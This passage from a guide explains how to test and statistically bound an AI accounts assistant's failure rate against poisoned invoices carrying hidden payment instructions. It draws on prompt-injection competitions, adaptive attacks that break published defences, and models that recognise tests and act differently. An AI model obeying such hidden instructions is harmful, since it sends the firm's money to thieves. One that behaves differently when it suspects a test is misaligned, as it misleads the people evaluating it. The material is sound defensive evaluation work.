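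A firm that wants a second AI judge should probably choose one from another developer, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same company or have the same base architecture. This helps only up to a point, because that paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that better models tend to make more similar errors.

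The team can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by sending the same harmful calls to both and counting those that pass both. A check's own score is a poor guide to this overlap. Yang added a pack of rules that cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges had missed.

### What no failures in 300 runs shows

Suppose the firm adds a written payment rule to the assistant's standing instructions, and the team repeats the simulated stage with 300 new invoices. The invoices need to be new because the firm may have tailored the rule to the old ones. This time, the assistant makes no harmful attempts.

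The same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If the assistant's true failure rate were above about 1%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After only ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% by the exact formula.

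Three hundred runs can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

A low failure rate per invoice can still make a failure likely over many invoices. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

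The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If the team had used 30 invoices ten times each, and the assistant nearly always treated a given invoice the same way, the 300 runs would provide little more evidence than 30, and the bound would be closer to 9.5%. Kaur describes a more serious version of the problem, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole test, so that more runs mostly repeat the same decision.

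### Setting aside the runs that the assistant recognised

Suppose 120 of the 300 runs (40%) show signs that the assistant took the invoice for a test. If the team excludes those runs, 180 remain, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/180), or about 1.7%.

This correction rests on strong assumptions. One is that the team has found every run in which the assistant suspected a test, including any where it never wrote the suspicion down. If the team missed any, some of the remaining 180 runs belong with the 120.

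Another is that suspicion made the 120 runs worthless as evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated suspicion had little effect on behaviour and another in which it made a model refuse more often. If suspicion did not change behaviour in these runs, the team has discarded good evidence and the original bound of 1% still holds.

The adjustment also assumes that the 180 invoices resemble the ones the firm wants to know about. The assistant may have recognised the clumsy attacks, so the remaining set would be harder and 1.7% would be a cautious estimate. Or it may have recognised the boldest demands, and the remaining runs would then provide little evidence about large thefts. In the worst case, all 120 recognised invoices would have fooled an assistant that suspected nothing, and the true rate for the whole set would be at least 40%.

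The team should therefore write its rule for excluding runs before it sees the outcomes, and report both bounds. If 40% of the runs look staged, the team will probably learn more by rebuilding the least convincing invoices than by adjusting the arithmetic.

### From the shadow copy to the live assistant

A bound from simulated tools may not hold with real mail. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were good on the whole, but one was wrong by a factor of 21. The team can look for such a difference in the shadow stage, before money is involved.

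For a month, including the end-of-month rush, the team compares how the shadow copy and the working assistant handle ordinary invoices. The team also gives the copy 30 poisoned invoices, including those that came closest to succeeding in simulation.

One harmful attempt ends the stage. The simulation could still be right, since an assistant with a true rate of 1.7% has a 40% chance of making at least one attempt in 30 runs. But the simulation could also have lacked something, such as a forgotten permission or an old email that makes the fraud look plausible. The team needs to find out which is true before it involves the live assistant.

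If the shadow stage is clean, the team sends 20 poisoned invoices to the working assistant, one at a time and only while someone who can halt the drill is on duty. The hidden text names the firm's own decoy account and mailbox. The gateway holds any payment to the decoy account, tells the assistant that the payment is queued, and releases ordinary payments as usual. Using the cautious figures from the earlier stages, the team can expect 20 × 0.017 × 0.05 = 0.017 escapes, just under its limit.

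The decoys reduce the danger further, because the firm loses money only if the gateway fails to catch a payment and the assistant has chosen an account that isn't a decoy.

Twenty clean live runs are weak evidence about the assistant's behaviour, because on their own they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The live stage is for finding faults in the deployment, many of which show up in a single run. If the payment limit is missing from the live configuration, the first £4,800 request will reveal it. If the assistant never makes that request, the team itself sends the call to test the hold.

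In the last step, the team lets one payment proceed to the decoy account to see whether the clerk, the accounts software or the bank stops it. This step removes a protection, so the team takes it only after seeing every other part of the drill work.

### Three different failure rates

The 1.7% bound applies to a fixed set of attacks that the team wrote in advance. People often confuse this fixed-attack rate with two other rates. One is the rate after a search, which is the share of the attacker's goals that someone can reach by trying an attack, seeing how it fails and improving it. The other is the rate in ordinary service, which is how often the assistant does harm in its normal work, when most invoices contain no attack.

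A public competition in 2025 shows how far apart such figures can be. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how the security company Gray Swan AI and AISI invited people to attack agents running on 22 models. Over about a month, almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes across 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They attacked either by chatting with the agent or by hiding instructions in material it would read.

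The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The published success rate is 12.7% because Zou and colleagues divided the successes by user sessions instead of attempts. The rate per session was 27.1% for hidden instructions alone. Every model eventually failed on every behaviour the participants targeted, so an agent could resist nearly 97% of attempts and still eventually carry out every behaviour a persistent attacker targets.

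The competition is also known for how few queries it took to break an agent, a result that comes from a follow-up test using queries drawn from 4,700 attacks that had already worked in the competition. Across the 19 models tested, a single query made the agent break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten queries did so for nearly all of them on most models. These figures measure how quickly an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks can succeed, and don't include the work of building that collection.

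Newer models resist such attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate is close to the 2025 figure, but the second competition used only hidden instructions, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also kept it out of its final answer to the user. By autumn 2026, some of the latest models failed on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition.

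Attacks that search for a way past a defence still succeed where fixed attacks fail, so it is too early to call the problem nearly solved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

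*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured both rates on the same 1,024 web tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an attacker could revise each attack up to 64 times, success rose to between 31% and 95%. A firm choosing between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 based on the original attacks would have picked GPT-5.5, which had the lowest rate of any model at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5. But when the attacker could revise, attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Sonnet 5.

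The result of a search for attacks also depends on which model runs it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents shared notes while looking for attacks in 100 scenarios. With 150 tries per scenario, agents running on three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon. Agents running on Argon itself broke it in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when they had up to 320 tries. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and the goals were harmless calls such as logging someone's blood pressure, which a model may resist less than it would a theft. Even so, resisting every attack from last year's attacker is weak evidence that a model will resist this year's.

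Defences outside the model may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence, Progent, and found that an adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard one. The adapted attack was a single handwritten one, so a longer search might have done better. A search can also fail because it is poorly designed. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that scored zero against most of the defences it faced and so had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count those scores as evidence of robustness.

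In the accounts drill, the team can search for attacks during the simulated stage and use the best few in the shadow and live stages. A real thief who only sends invoices gets much less feedback than these researchers did, since the thief sees little except whether the money arrives. But a thief can practise on another agent that uses the same model, and Zou and colleagues found that attacks that work on one model often work on others.

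To estimate how often thefts would succeed in ordinary service, the firm also needs to know how many attacks arrive. Suppose the mailbox gets two hostile invoices a month. With the first version of the assistant, which obeyed 20% of them, and a gateway that misses 5%, the firm can expect 0.02 successful thefts a month, or about one every four years. If the thieves search first and fool the assistant 90% of the time, it can expect about one a year.

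The drill supplies the last two numbers but not the first. The frauds that clerks have already caught give a minimum for the first. Harm that nobody provoked is additional, and a small test can easily miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks by measuring how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, then projecting from the riskiest queries to much larger volumes. The accounts team could apply the idea by rerunning its most troublesome ordinary invoices many times instead of running every invoice once.

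### What to disclose in the report

A model can have several accurate failure rates, depending on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards, so a single percentage can leave out most of what matters about a drill. VentureBeat gives several figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

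The report on the accounts drill should therefore give the setting, the number of tries and the state of the safeguards next to each result, along with the details below.

| What to disclose | In the accounts drill |
|---|---|
| Changes from service conditions | Scripted tools in the first stage, decoy payees, held payments, any rule added for the drill |
| Blocked actions | Harmful attempts and escapes as separate counts, for each stage |
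| Signs of awareness | 120 of 300 runs, how the team looked for them, and the bound with and without those runs |
| Safeguards | Which were on, including the model supplier's own filters |
| The attack | Written in advance or found by search, and the number of tries allowed |
| Runs left out | How many, and why, such as invoices that never reached the assistant |

Blocked actions are the results most easily left out of a report, because a firm that stopped every payment may feel that nothing happened. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a study of a public contest to hijack an email assistant, separates the attacks that got the assistant to send the email the attacker wanted from those that also evaded the defences. The difference between the two counts shows how much the defences contributed. After the first round of the accounts drill, the firm could truthfully report either "no escapes" or "60 harmful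 attempts, all stopped", but only from the second would the directors learn that they rely on a single filter to prevent a loss.

A report should also give the number of runs behind every rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Inderjeet Singh, 2026) gives 16.8% as the upper limit on the true violation rate of an agent with no violations in 20 runs. That limit uses a slightly stricter standard than the 95% bound above. A reader who saw only "0%" couldn't tell that result from one based on 20,000 runs.

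The team should record which model answered each call, not just the model it requested. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, the service supplied an older version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only evidence of the substitution was a field that Yang had chosen to save with every call. Without such a record, an accounts team could certify a version of its assistant that it had not tested.

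If the accounts gateway sends doubtful payments to a clerk, the team should report them separately and say what the clerk did with each one. In Yang's study, AI judges could answer "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those answers counted as successes or misses, and each reversal favoured the judge that answered "review" most often.
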